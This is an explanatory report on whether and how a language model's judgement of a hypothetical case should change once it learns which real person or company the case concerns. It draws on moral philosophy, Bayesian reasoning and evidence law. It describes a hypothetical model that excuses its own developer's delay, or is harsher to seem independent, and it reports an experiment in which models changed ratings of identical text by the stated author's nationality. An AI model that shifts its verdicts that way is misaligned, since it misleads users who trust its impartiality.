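# When a model's answer should change after it learns who a hypothetical is about

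## Hypotheticals, names and the parts of an answer

People often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, moral and legal questions without naming who is involved. A user describes what a company or a person did, asks whether it was wrong, and gets a judgement. Sometimes the user then says who it was. In this report, a hypothetical is a case described with the people or companies unnamed or invented. The reveal is the moment the model learns which real person or company the hypothetical is about.

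A model's answer may change after the reveal, sometimes for good reason. The model may have relevant information about the named company, or a sentence that harmed nobody when no one was named may now be defamatory or expose a private person to strangers. In other conversations nothing relevant has changed, but the answer gets gentler because the company built the model, or because the person is powerful or is the user. Identity-sensitivity is any difference in the answer that comes from who the case is about. Favouritism is identity-sensitivity that no relevant fact, risk or duty explains.

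### Nathan's parable and the partial judge

One of the oldest recorded reveals is in the Bible. King David had taken Bathsheba, the wife of Uriah the Hittite, and arranged Uriah's death. In *2 Samuel, Chapter 12*, as published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the prophet Nathan asks David to judge a case. A rich man with large flocks had to feed a visitor, but he spared his own animals and took the only lamb of a poor neighbour, who had raised it with his children. When David angrily says that the man deserves death and must repay the lamb four times over, Nathan replies, "You are the man!"

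David does not take the judgement back. He says that he has sinned, and Nathan then tells him that he will not die, although his child will. So the finding of wrongdoing stands after the reveal, but the death sentence is lifted after he confesses. In *Matthew Henry's Commentary*, a Protestant work of the early eighteenth century, Henry admired how Nathan treated the king "as if he had been a common person".

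The parable only loosely matches what David did. It contains no adultery, and only the lamb dies, so it takes an argument to get from one case to the other. Henry argues that if the man who took a lamb deserved to die, so does the man who took a wife. He also allows that readers may find death too severe for the theft of a lamb, and attributes the severity to David's rough temper at the time. A judge can therefore judge a case the same way before and after learning who it is about, and still have been wrong from the start.

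The judge behaves worse in the second case, a fable called "The Partial Judge". It is one of the reading lessons in Noah Webster's *The American Spelling Book*, which was first published in 1783 and had sold 100 million copies by the end of the nineteenth century, according to Teach US History's *The American Spelling Book*. A farmer tells a lawyer that his bull has gored one of the lawyer's oxen, and asks how he can make it good. The lawyer expects one of the farmer's oxen in return. The farmer agrees that this is only justice, but says he has made a mistake: the lawyer's bull killed the farmer's ox. The lawyer says this "alters the case" and that he will enquire into the affair, "and if". The farmer interrupts to say that there would have been no "if" had the lawyer been as ready to do justice to others as to exact it from them.

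Webster's *Elementary Spelling Book* of 1829 also carried the fable, according to a catalogue record in the Creighton Archives (2016). It is probably the source of the American saying that it depends whose ox is gored. Readers of Languagehat's blog post *Whose Ox Is Gored* traced the story further back. In a 1670 collection of English proverbs, the lawyer Edmund Plowden tells a neighbour that he has a very good remedy against some hogs that trespassed on the neighbour's ground. The neighbour replies that the hogs are Plowden's, and Plowden answers that in that case things are different. Martin Luther told a version in 1546, in which a peasant woman asks the village magistrate what she is owed by the owner of a strange cow that gored hers. The magistrate says sixty groschen. When she tells him the cow was his, he answers that this is another matter and pays nothing.

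Luther's version is the better model of a reveal because only one thing changes. The magistrate has accepted the woman's account and set the price before he learns who will pay. In Webster's version the two men swap places, which gives the lawyer a partial excuse. The farmer first made an admission that would have lost him an ox, then an accusation that would have gained him one, and a careful judge checks an accusation harder than an admission. The bull's history was also worth checking. Under the rule in Exodus 21, which one of Languagehat's readers quotes, the two owners normally share the loss when one ox kills another. The owner of the goring animal owes a whole ox only if people already knew that it gored and he failed to keep it in. An honest enquiry could therefore have changed what the lawyer owed. But it could equally have changed what the farmer owed, and the lawyer saw no need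 for one when he thought the farmer was liable. The farmer's complaint appeals to the old principle that like cases deserve like judgements.

### What a model has to go on when it learns a name

A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, including books, news and web pages, by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Much of the text is about real people and companies, so a trained model can state many facts about a famous person correctly. It usually has little information about a private individual, and it may produce something false that sounds right. The training text also stops at a certain date. For anything later, the model depends on information it receives during the conversation, such as the user's account, an attached document or web search results.

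Once the subject of a hypothetical is named, everything the model learned in association with that name can affect its answer. Some of it is evidence about the case, but some is reputation, old gossip or the company's own publicity.

Two kinds of document also shape the answer. A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may set a role (such as a shop's help desk), list topics to avoid, or give the model's name and maker. A specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is a document that a developer publishes to describe how its models should behave. It is the natural place for a rule about names because it covers the developer's models much more widely than a system prompt, which applies to one product or conversation.

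A model may also have information about its own developer. Developers commonly train a chatbot to give its name and theirs when asked, the system prompt may repeat both, and the training text is likely to contain news about the company. When a hypothetical turns out to be about that company, the model is judging a party it has ties to, much as the lawyer was. Unlike the lawyer, who stood to lose an ox, a model owns nothing, so any own-company bias (a tilt in its answers toward the company that developed it) must come from its training or instructions. Researchers have measured such bias in current models.

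### Six parts of an answer

Suppose a company finds a defect in its product and tells customers six weeks later. A user asks whether this was wrong but gives no names.

The user has stipulated that there was a defect, that the company found it, and that six weeks passed before customers heard. The model should not dispute these facts while it judges the hypothetical. The user has not said how dangerous the defect was, what the company did during the six weeks, or whether a regulator already knew. A sensible answer identifies which of these details would matter. It will contain most of the following parts, and the reveal raises a separate question about each.

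| Part of the answer | In the running case, before the reveal | What to ask after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | A company should promptly warn customers of a fault that could hurt them | Does the model hold the named company to the same rule? |
| Beliefs about the facts | Six weeks is long enough that the company probably understood the fault | Has the model gained evidence about this company, and how strong is it? |
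| Conditional verdict | If the fault was dangerous and nothing excused the wait, the wait was wrong | On the same facts, is the judgement the same? |
| Claims about the person | None, since no real company is in view | Does the model now assert that this company did it, and on what grounds? |
| Willingness to help with an action | The model drafts a complaint or a public post | Could the same help now hurt someone? |
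| Tone, with any disclosure | Blunt, with no ties to mention | Has the tone softened, and does the model state any tie to the company? |

The conditional verdict is the part of an answer that most resembles David's judgement. It has the form "if these facts hold, this was wrong", and it asserts nothing about a real person. The verdict depends on the facts and the standard applied to them, so if both stay the same, learning the person's name is a poor reason to change it.

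Beliefs about the facts are different, because a name can add information. Suppose the model has read a regulator's report that the named company stopped sales on the second day and spent the six weeks tracing the buyers. The user had left this detail out, and it may well make the judgement on the real episode milder. The original conditional verdict still stands, because it was about a wait with no excuse. A clear answer states the added fact, so that the user can check it and ask whether it would have counted for any other company.

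A claim about the person is an assertion that a named person or company did, is or intends something. Such a claim can change while its words stay the same. "The company hid a defect from its customers" accuses nobody when the company is hypothetical. After a reveal, the same sentence accuses a real business, perhaps on the user's word alone, so a model that repeated its first answer word for word would be asserting something new. To keep its judgement the same, the model has to add the "if" that the hypothetical had supplied. The lawyer's "if" was suspect because he had not needed one when the farmer was paying. A model can use "if" fairly as long as it does so for every named company.

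Whether a model should help depends more on the consequences than on its judgement of the conduct. Drafting a furious public post about an unnamed company is close to a writing exercise. If the post names the company, it may reach the company's staff and customers, who would be harmed if the story were false. A model could reasonably ask for evidence before drafting the named version without changing its opinion of the conduct. Tone is easy to overlook because two answers can reach the same verdict while only one is full of sympathy for the company's difficult position. A disclosure, such as that the company built the model, belongs with tone because it helps the user interpret the rest of the answer.

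Asking only whether a model's answer changed is therefore too coarse. The usual test is a name swap, which gives a model the same case with different names and compares the answers. If the tester records only whether the texts differ, a proper refusal to accuse a real company counts the same as a softened verdict. A tester who records only the verdict will miss a model that condemns two companies equally but helps the user complain about just one of them. Anyone who sets an invariance, a requirement that some part of the answer stay the same when the name changes, has to specify which part.

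### An acceptable change and an unacceptable one

Suppose the model first answers that waiting six weeks was wrong if the defect could injure people and the company had no good reason to wait. The user then names a well-known appliance maker. The model replies that its view of such conduct is the same, but that it has no information showing that this company behaved this way and has only the user's account to go on. The second answer is longer and more guarded, and it adds a statement about evidence. This change is acceptable because the standard and the conditional verdict are the same, and the added statement concerns a claim about a particular company that the user had not made before naming it.

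Now suppose the user names the model's own developer, and the model replies that six weeks is a normal period for a responsible investigation, though it said nothing like this about the unnamed company. The length of a responsible investigation does not depend on who built the model, so the model has applied a different standard, and the user has no way of seeing that. This change is unacceptable. It would be just as bad if the model were harsher on its developer in order to look independent.

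The remark about six weeks may be true. Some defects do take that long to confirm, and a model might have a sound reason to say so. If so, the remark belonged in the first answer, and it also belongs in the answer about a rival. If the name tells the model something specific about this defect, the model can state what it learned. Without such a fact, offering a defence only when the developer is named is favouritism, even if the defence sounds reasonable.

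### Who the case is about and who is asking

Many different people might ask a model about the running case. A customer with the product at home wants to know whether to stop using it. An engineer inside the company may want to know how to report the delay, and a journalist may want to know what she can safely print. Good answers to these people will differ in emphasis and in the help they offer, even though the company and the facts are the same. These differences come from who is asking, whereas identity-sensitivity concerns who the case is about. A name swap therefore has to keep the asker the same to measure identity-sensitivity.

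The two are easy to confuse because a reveal often supplies both at once. A user who writes "the company is my employer" has said something about the company and something about himself. In Luther's tale, the woman asks the question, and the magistrate who judges it also owns the cow. When Nathan asks, David is both the judge and the man in the story. With a language model, the judge is always the model, but the person in the story may be someone outside the conversation, the developer, or the user asking the questions.

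## Treating like cases alike, and whether a name can be a reason

The farmer's complaint about the lawyer has three premises, which apply equally well to a language model.

1. Cases that are alike in every relevant respect deserve the same judgement.
2. A bare name is not a relevant respect.
3. A fully stipulated hypothetical fixes every relevant respect.

Together they imply that the conditional verdict must stay the same after the model learns who the hypothetical is about. If the hypothetical already specified everything relevant, the model learns only a name, and if the name is irrelevant, the model is still judging the same case. This conclusion applies only to the conditional verdict, not to the rest of the answer.

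Philosophers have attacked all three premises, and the third is false as it stands.

### Hare's debtor

The first two premises come from the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he held that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make a similar judgement about any case that is like it in the relevant respects, or contradict themselves. He reasoned that an act is right or wrong because of something about it, so it makes no sense to say that two acts are alike in every way except that one of them is wrong.

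Lemasters's *Hare on Universalizability* describes Hare's main example. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B is inclined to say that he ought to imprison A for not paying. But that "ought" rests on a principle about anyone in B's position, and C is in that position toward B, so B must also say that C ought to imprison him. For Hare, a sincere moral "ought" also prescribes, so B would have to say "let C put me into prison". He is unwilling to say this, so he has to give up the judgement about A.

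The argument works even if C does not exist. If B protests that his own debt is different, Hare asks him to imagine a case exactly like A's in which B is the debtor. B may then treat a feature as relevant only if he would still do so when somebody else had it. This is very close to an imagined name swap.

Only part of the argument carries over to a language model. B gives way because he does not want to go to prison, and a model has no debts and no prison to fear, but the demand for consistency still applies. A model that condemns an appliance maker's six-week wait and excuses its own developer's has to identify a difference between them or withdraw one of the verdicts. Hare's principle does not determine which verdict to withdraw, since he presented universalizability as a thesis of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows. A model that excused both companies would satisfy the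 principle, so a developer could meet a demand for invariance by making its models lenient toward every company, which would be bad for customers.

B can also avoid the problem by making no moral judgement about A at all. Hare admitted that he could not force anyone to judge. But he added that a person who freely judges others and declines to judge his own conduct must either have a principle that separates the cases or admit that his judgements are not moral ones. The same applies to a model that gives a plain verdict on an unnamed company and on every rival, but answers that the question is too complicated when the company is its developer.

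Alasdair MacIntyre, one of the critics Lemasters discusses, thought that Hare had mistaken one kind of morality for the logic of all morality. A pacifist may believe that he ought to stay out of a war and still refuse, on moral grounds, to condemn people who fight in it. MacIntyre considered judging everyone by the same standard a political ideal of liberals. Lemasters answers that MacIntyre does not address the underlying claim that acts are right or wrong because of their features. The dispute matters less for a language model than it did for Hare, because a developer can adopt a single standard as a policy for a system that answers questions from the public, whether or not the word "moral" requires it.

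### Captain Vere and the reader

Peter Winch attacked the first premise in a 1965 paper, "The Universalisability of Moral Judgements", with an example from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, which Vaughan (2025) retells in *Moral Particulars in Literature*. Claggart, a superior on a naval ship, falsely accuses the sailor Billy Budd of inciting a mutiny. Budd, too outraged to speak, strikes and kills him. Captain Vere must choose between military law, under which Budd hangs, and natural justice, which favours mercy, and he condemns Budd.

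Winch put himself in Vere's place and found that he could not have done what Vere did, but he did not conclude that Vere was wrong. They had weighed the same considerations and reached opposite decisions, and Winch wrote of such a pair that "it can be that both are correct" (quoted in Thomas 1997, *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*). He denied that this made an act right merely because the agent thought so.

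If so, two cases can differ only in who is deciding and still deserve different verdicts. But Winch was writing about how a person judges what he himself is about to do. Hertzberg explains in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement* that Winch had turned to the significance people's own acts have for them, as distinct from the acts of others. A model that judges a company's six-week wait is judging someone else's conduct after the event, as Melville's reader judges Vere's.

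If hanging Budd was right for Vere and would have been wrong for Winch, a reader who judges them both still has to know which man is which. But the reader needs to know only each man's character, including what he could and could not bring himself to do after honest thought, and a user could stipulate all of that about an unnamed captain. So Winch's example may show that more respects are relevant, but it does not show that a name is one of them.

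The example is also open to doubt. Vaughan, who is sympathetic to Winch, points out that Vere thinks anyone in his position should follow the military code, which is the sort of universal judgement Winch wanted to do without. In *On Moral Dilemmas*, Alweiss (2003) argues that Winch's examples from film and literature fail to prove his point. In *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, Zaibert (2021) concludes that the like-cases principle survives challenges of this kind "in a sense".

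Thomas accepts Winch's description of the case and still holds that moral reasons are impartial. He distinguishes a moral judgement's evaluation of a situation, which is true or false and which two people can agree on, from its role in guiding action. That role belongs to a particular agent's point of view, so two people may differ there. A similar distinction helps with language models. The conditional verdict evaluates what a company did, while drafting a public accusation would be the model's own act. Learning which company it is can therefore change whether the model should draft the accusation without changing the verdict.

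### Names and ties

Don Locke, another critic of Hare, imagined a man who says that he should rule because his name is Nimrod Q. Poindexter. The man accepts the general principle that anyone with that name ought to rule, which is all that logic requires for his name to count as a reason. Anyone who replies that a name is morally irrelevant is already making a moral claim. Lemasters defends Hare by saying that the test is whether Nimrod would accept the principle if he were one of the subjects, not whether his reason is a good one. Most people in Nimrod's place would give up the principle, but Hare's logic cannot change the mind of someone who would still accept it, whom Hare called a fanatic.

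Locke is right that the second premise needs moral support, but that support is easy to find. When a company changes its name, nobody thinks its silence about a defect last year becomes less wrong. One American company called Delta is an airline and another makes taps, and if one does something wrong, the other is not to blame for it.

However, people rarely favour someone because of a name. They give reasons such as "she is my wife" or "he gave me my first job". These are real relations between two parties, and they can be good reasons for treating one person differently from another. The best-known defender of this view is Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams discussed a man who can rescue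 either his wife or another person in equal danger, but not both. Some moral theorists would have him reason that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said that this gives him "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough to move him.

Williams objected to what goes through the husband's mind. He did not claim that this husband has a reason other husbands lack, and Hare could agree that any husband may save his own wife first. The marriage also matters only to whom the man rescues. If his wife had pushed the other person into the water, being married to her would not make the push less wrong. Similarly, a mother can pay for her son's lawyer and visit him in prison while agreeing that he committed the robbery.

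Friendship comes closest to an exception. A good friend is slow to believe the worst, and some philosophers consider this part of being a friend. But this kind of charity is about doubting that the thing happened, so it doesn't apply to a hypothetical, which stipulates what happened.

It is uncertain whether a language model can care about anyone as the husband cares about his wife, but it does serve a user and operate under its developer's rules. These working relationships can justify partiality about whom to serve. A model helping a tenant write to her landlord need not argue the landlord's side, and it may keep its developer's instructions confidential, much as an employee keeps a trade secret. Neither relationship is a reason for the model to change its verdict in that party's favour. Even a lawyer, who works for one client, harms that client by telling him that a weak case is strong.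 The developer has even less claim on the model's judgement than the client has on the lawyer's, because a user who asks whether a company acted wrongly has not asked for someone to defend that company.

The model also differs from the husband in how many people benefit from its kind of partiality. Many people in danger have somebody who would save them first, but a popular model that favors its developer does so in conversation after conversation. A rival developer might have a model that favors it instead, while a customer with a complaint has no model that favors them.

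### Facts the user left out

The third premise's strongest opponent is Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism. Vaughan defines particularism as the view that there is a right thing to do in every circumstance, but that each situation is unique and must be judged on its particulars. Dancy's version, in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if the borrower finds out that the lender had stolen it from a library.

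The judgment of the six-week wait can reverse in the same way. Suppose the product is an electronic lock, and the defect lets anyone open it with a phone. A public warning on the first day would have told burglars how to get in before the company could fix it. The silence now counts in the company's favour, provided that it spent the six weeks writing the fix. Then suppose it told its own directors on the first day so that they could change their locks at home. Its silence toward everybody else looks bad again. A user can always add another fact that might change the judgment again.

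So no description a person could type specifies a case in every relevant respect. Vaughan raises a related difficulty for particularism, which needs some point at which to stop describing. He compares the danger of never stopping to the fate of Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who takes in so much of every situation that he cannot function.

In a hypothetical, the user can stipulate that no further facts would change the verdict. "Nothing excused the wait" rules out every excuse, which no list of facts can do. If the user does not say this, the model can make it a condition of its verdict, which then still holds after the model learns who the case is about.

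The drawback of this repair is that "If nothing excused it, it was wrong" is close to a truism, and a model could repeat it about any company without telling the user anything. To be useful, the verdict has to name the excuses it sets aside. The user can check "Six weeks was too long, unless an early warning would have helped burglars" against the real episode. Naming the excuses also limits what the model can add after it learns that the company is its developer, because the user can see that a new excuse was missing from the first answer.

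Particularism does not make name swaps pointless, either. Dancy doubts that a feature keeps its force in a different case, but he does not claim that two cases could differ morally when all their other features are also the same. A tester who changes only an invented name, about which the model has no information, presents two such cases, so Dancy's view would not justify different verdicts.

### The charge that the principle is empty

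Much of this argument is unnecessary if the law professor Peter Westen is right. In "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982), Westen argued that "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own. Burton sets out Westen's reasoning in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, a reply from the same year. The principle would apply to nobody if it required people to be alike in every respect, and it would require the same treatment for everybody if likeness in any respect were enough. It must therefore mean likeness in the respect that matters morally, and only a moral or legal standard can determine which respect that is. But once people have that standard, they can apply it to each case without comparing cases.

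One standard is that a company should promptly warn customers of a fault that could hurt them. It applies to the model's developer because the developer is a company with customers. A model that excuses the developer has misapplied the standard. For Westen, that is the whole mistake, and it doesn't matter how the model treated an appliance maker.

Burton replies that rules are empty in the same sense. He imagines one law against hanging the governor in effigy and another against hanging any person, the governor included. Both kinds of hanging express a political opinion, and both harm the governor's interests. The words "freedom of speech" in the US Constitution do not settle which kind it protects. A court must ask whether hanging an effigy is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging one's spouse. That is a judgement of likeness, so anyone who rejects equality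 as empty must also reject rules.

"Promptly" raises the same problem. The word does not settle whether six weeks is prompt, so the model has to compare the wait with other delays over other defects. Favouritism can enter at that step, because a model could state the same rule for every company and then compare its developer with slow firms and a rival with fast ones. Westen would call this a misapplied rule too. A tester could not detect it from the wording of the rule, but could by comparing the two answers. The tester would not need to decide first how long a warning ought to take, because if the model gives contradictory verdicts on the same facts, at least one of them is wrong.

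Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the usual principle is a tautology, but identifies another version that is not. On this version, the way one person was treated is itself a reason to treat an identically placed person the same way. Following it would sometimes lead a model to a worse answer. If the model's first verdict was too harsh, it would have a reason to be too harsh again after the reveal. It would do better to correct the verdict and tell the user that the correction applies to the unnamed company as well, because a correction that comes only after the developer's name would otherwise look just like favouritism.

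### Deciding what is relevant

Once the third premise includes a stopping point, the argument shows that a model must be able to explain why it changed its conditional verdict after a reveal. The explanation must identify a feature of the conduct, other than who did it, that the first answer left open, and the model must give that feature the same weight for anyone else in the same circumstances. "A warning would have helped burglars" meets this requirement if it is true. "This company is known for taking safety seriously" does not, because a reputation is not something the company did during the six weeks.

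The burden does not settle which features matter, and Hare's requirement is too weak to do so alone. Locke's other example was the divine right of kings. The principle that whoever receives power from God ought to rule is general in form but applies to only one person at a time. Someone could write a similar rule for companies: a firm may wait six weeks if it builds chatbots, has its headquarters in San Francisco and publishes a constitution for its models. The rule contains no name, and a stubborn enough defender could apply it consistently. It is a bad rule because a firm's address and publications have nothing to do with how soon its customers need to hear about a danger. Recognizing this requires a view of what warnings are for, which consistency does not provide.

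A fact can also be more relevant to one part of an answer than to another. If a hypothetical stipulates that a company waited six weeks without an excuse, the company's three earlier cover-ups have little bearing on whether the wait was wrong. They matter a good deal to whether anyone should believe the company when it says it spent those weeks on a repair. How much they should change a model's beliefs about the real episode is a question about evidence.

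## A name as evidence about what happened

The user in the running case has stipulated that the company waited six weeks, but not why. Its engineers may have needed time to confirm the fault, or its managers may have decided to keep quiet. Suppose that a model with no other information estimates a 20% chance that the delay was deliberate. The user then names the company, and the model has information from court judgments that this company has hidden faults from its customers before. Suppose also that companies that delay on purpose are three times as likely to have such a record as companies that delay for innocent reasons.

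Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how much likelier the evidence is if the delay was deliberate than if it was not, and here it is 3. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting companies gives the same result. Of 1,000 companies that waited six weeks, 200 did so on purpose. If 30% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800 have a record of concealment, that makes 60 deliberate delayers and 80 innocent ones. The 60 are about 43% of the 140 companies with such a record.

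This calculation changes only the model's belief about the reason for the delay. Its standard for how soon a company should warn customers stays the same, and so does its conditional verdict. The model still shouldn't say that the company hid the defect, because the probability of that is 43% and an innocent delay is more likely.

Such a calculation can easily start from the wrong group. *Character Evidence Issues in the O.J. Simpson Case* (Park, 1996) gives an example from the trial of the former football star O. J. Simpson for the murder of his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson. Alan Dershowitz, one of Simpson's lawyers, called the evidence that Simpson had beaten her "massively irrelevant", because 99.9% of men who abuse their wives do not go on to kill them. But the jury also knew that somebody had killed her. Using Dershowitz's figures and some from an almanac, the statistician I. J. Good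 estimated that when a battered wife is murdered, the husband is the killer between a third and a half of the time. A company's defender could make Dershowitz's mistake by pointing out that even secretive firms disclose most of their defects on time, when the relevant group is secretive firms that have already let six weeks pass.

Park also notes that the more common battering was among husbands, the less it singled out Simpson. Likewise, if 60% of companies that delay deliberately have a record of concealment, but so do 50% of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the name raises the probability from 20% to about 23%.

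### When the name has nothing left to add

Suppose the user's first message included the sentence "The managers chose to hide the defect." Within the hypothetical, the delay is then certain to have been deliberate, whatever the company's record. If the model learns that the company is its own developer and suggests that the managers probably needed the time, it has ignored a stipulated fact. It would make the same mistake if it treated a notorious company's delay as even more deliberate.

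A user can also stipulate the record and leave the motive open: "The company had twice before hidden faults from its customers." The model should then reach 43% before it learns any name, and remain at 43% afterwards. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term for this relationship is screening off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) defines it, C screens A off from E when

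P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

Once C is known, A makes no difference to the probability of E. A falling barometer is normally a sign of a storm, but it tells someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped nothing more about the storm. In the running case, A is the company's name, C is its record and E is a deliberate delay. The definition uses only probabilities, although causal diagrams show such connections as arrows.

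*Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2021) shows that screening off can be partial, using the haemophilia of Queen Victoria's descendants. Her son Leopold had the disease, her daughter Alice carried the gene, and Alice's son Rupert had the disease. If we know only that Alice was a carrier, Rupert's chance of having the disease is one half, whatever Leopold's condition. If we know only that she was not a carrier, she could have been either healthy or a haemophiliac, and Leopold's condition would show which. If he had the disease, Alice and Rupert must have had it too, and if he did not, neither did they. A complete description of Alice would make Leopold's condition irrelevant, but "not a carrier" leaves out whether she had the disease.

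"A record of concealment" is similarly broad. It could refer to a fine thirty years ago under different owners or to a cover-up last year by the present managers. If the name makes clear which it was, the model may be justified in changing its probability again. It should then state the detail that caused the change, so that the user can add it to the hypothetical and check whether the name still makes a difference.

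### "That is not what happened"

Learning who a hypothetical is about can also show that the user has the facts wrong. Suppose the user names a lock maker, and the model has information from a recall notice that the company published three days after it found the fault. The six weeks in the hypothetical are now a factual claim about a real company, and the evidence contradicts it.

The model should correct the facts and keep its conditional verdict. It could reply that a six-week wait without an excuse would have been wrong, but that this company warned customers after three days, according to the company's recall notice. If the model only defends the company, the user may think the model no longer considers such a six-week wait wrong. If it only repeats the verdict, the user may keep believing something false about a real business.

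How firmly a model should correct the user depends on the evidence. The recall notice might concern a different fault, or the delay might have happened after the model's training text ends. The user may also work for the company and know something that hasn't been reported. The model should therefore give the source and date of its information and leave room for the user to explain. Finding no report of a delay is even weaker evidence that none occurred, since many delays never reach the news.

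A model can also show favouritism through what it chooses to correct. If it corrects every exaggeration about its developer but not similar ones about a rival, it might mislead users without ever writing a false sentence. The same is true if it corrects only the errors that make its developer look bad. The model should also correct a user's account when it is too kind to the developer.

### Reputation, and an experiment with attributed authors

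Reputation is harder to handle than a record because it is often a summary of the same events. Suppose the model has already counted the court judgments, then triples the odds again because the company is "known for secrecy". The probability rises to 69%, although the second increase is based on no new evidence. In the previous example's terms, the record has screened off the reputation. If nobody knows the record, a reputation can be weak evidence that one exists.

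If a name changes the model's estimate of what happened, the model should be able to explain the change, just as it should for a changed verdict. It should be able to identify the fact behind the update and explain why that fact is more likely if the delay was deliberate. It can be hard to settle whether a name is evidence, as in the dispute over using a company's name in a forecast about an AI bubble. But if the model can cite only the name's associations, the change is a reputation effect.

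An experiment on authorship shows how large the effect of a label can be. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral write short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health systems and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, for 4,800 in total. All four models then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions. The blind condition gave no information about the author. The other nine attributed the text to a person, to a person from France, China or the USA, to a language model, or to one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings, and each statement's wording was the same in every condition.

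When no author was named, the models mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average ratings above 90%. All four models gave lower ratings when the statements were attributed to "a person from China." Deepseek Reasoner's ratings fell the most over the whole set, by 6.18%. On international politics, its ratings fell by 24.43%, Grok 2's by 14.22% and o3-mini's by only 2.64%, while Mistral's drop of 4.51% was not statistically significant. But on the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

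Some individual ratings changed more. Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 cut its rating of a proposal for universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the proposal was attributed to an American, with the explanation that it did not fit the American system.

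Germani and Spitale suggest that the models compared each text with the opinion they expected from its author, and attribute this to a shortcut learned in training rather than hostility toward Chinese people. If so, the models were partly judging whether the text fit its author instead of whether they agreed with it. An author's nationality may help predict what the author thinks, but it is no reason to disagree with an argument that can be judged directly. An eyewitness report would be different, because its value as evidence depends on who is reporting.

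The experiment varied the stated author of a text, whereas a reveal changes who a case is about, so the experiment's percentages can't predict the effect of a reveal. The models it tested are also well behind current ones. The experiment does show that a few words about who wrote a text can change a model's judgement of the same text, and that the model may then give a reason that sounds relevant.

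### Why courts keep some records from the jury

American courts often forbid the kind of inference that took the running case from 20% to 43%. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts*, 2015) bars using evidence of a person's character, or of their past crimes and other acts, to prove that they acted in accordance with that character on a particular occasion. A party may still use past acts to prove something else, such as a motive, knowledge of a danger or the absence of a mistake.

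*The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* (Goode, 2024) describes a dispute that resembles the running case. A shop owner who had bought a franchise from California Smoothie sued the company, claiming that its agent had no reasonable basis for predicting first-year sales of at least $250,000. Two former franchisees were ready to testify that the same agent had made similar predictions to them. The appeals court held their testimony inadmissible because its purpose was to show that the company had a propensity to behave this way.

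Courts may exclude such evidence even when they consider it relevant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a defendant's bad record might logically be persuasive, but that "it is said to weigh too much with the jury". In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), Justice David Souter distinguished two dangers. Jurors may overestimate how much an old crime raises the odds of a new one. They may also convict a defendant despite doubts about his guilt, because they think a bad person belongs in prison anyway.

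Old Chief's case also involved a kind of screening off. He was on trial for a new assault and for possessing a gun after a serious criminal conviction. He offered to concede the old conviction so that the jury would not hear that it was for an assault that badly injured someone. The prosecutor refused, and the jury convicted him on every count. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Souter accepted that the name of the old offence was technically relevant, but reasoned that the concession would have told the jury all it needed to know about the conviction, so the name could add little except prejudice.

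Sevier (2019) writes in *Legitimizing Character Evidence* that the rule's defenders have offered no empirical proof that jurors overvalue character evidence. Goode argues that the usual justifications for the rule are mostly about protecting criminal defendants, and he would let judges in civil cases decide whether to admit each piece of evidence. He also notes that courts often admit past acts under a permitted heading when the acts matter only as evidence of character. In late 2024, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) was still reviewing whether a 2020 amendment had helped prevent this.

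The first of Souter's dangers applies to a language model, but testers can measure it. They can ask the model for a probability before and after adding a record to the case, then calculate the likelihood ratio implied by the change. A model that moves from 20% to 80% has treated the record as 16 times as likely to exist if the delay was deliberate as if it was not. If the evidence supports a ratio of three, the model has given the record far too much weight. Results may differ between models, so the fact that courts exclude records is not by itself a reason for every model to ignore them.

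A model makes a mistake like the second one if it lets a company's bad record change the conditional verdict. In reaching that verdict, it should be as strict as the court in Old Chief's case and ignore the record. The opposite error is rewarding a company for its good name. Maimin, Algor and Moore (2026) write in *2nd Circ. Clarifies When Prior Good Acts May Be Admissible* that courts have also used Rule 404(b) to exclude past good conduct offered as evidence that a defendant acted lawfully.

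Jackson also gave unfair surprise as a reason for exclusion. This is a greater problem in a chat than in court, because the company in a user's story doesn't know about the conversation and has no lawyer there to challenge an old accusation. The model should therefore mention when a record is old or in dispute. But a model can read a long record without wasting jurors' time, and a customer who asks whether to trust a company's explanation has a good reason to want its history. A total ban on using the record would leave her worse informed. A better rule is for the model to use the record when the question is what probably happened, and to tell the user that it has done so.

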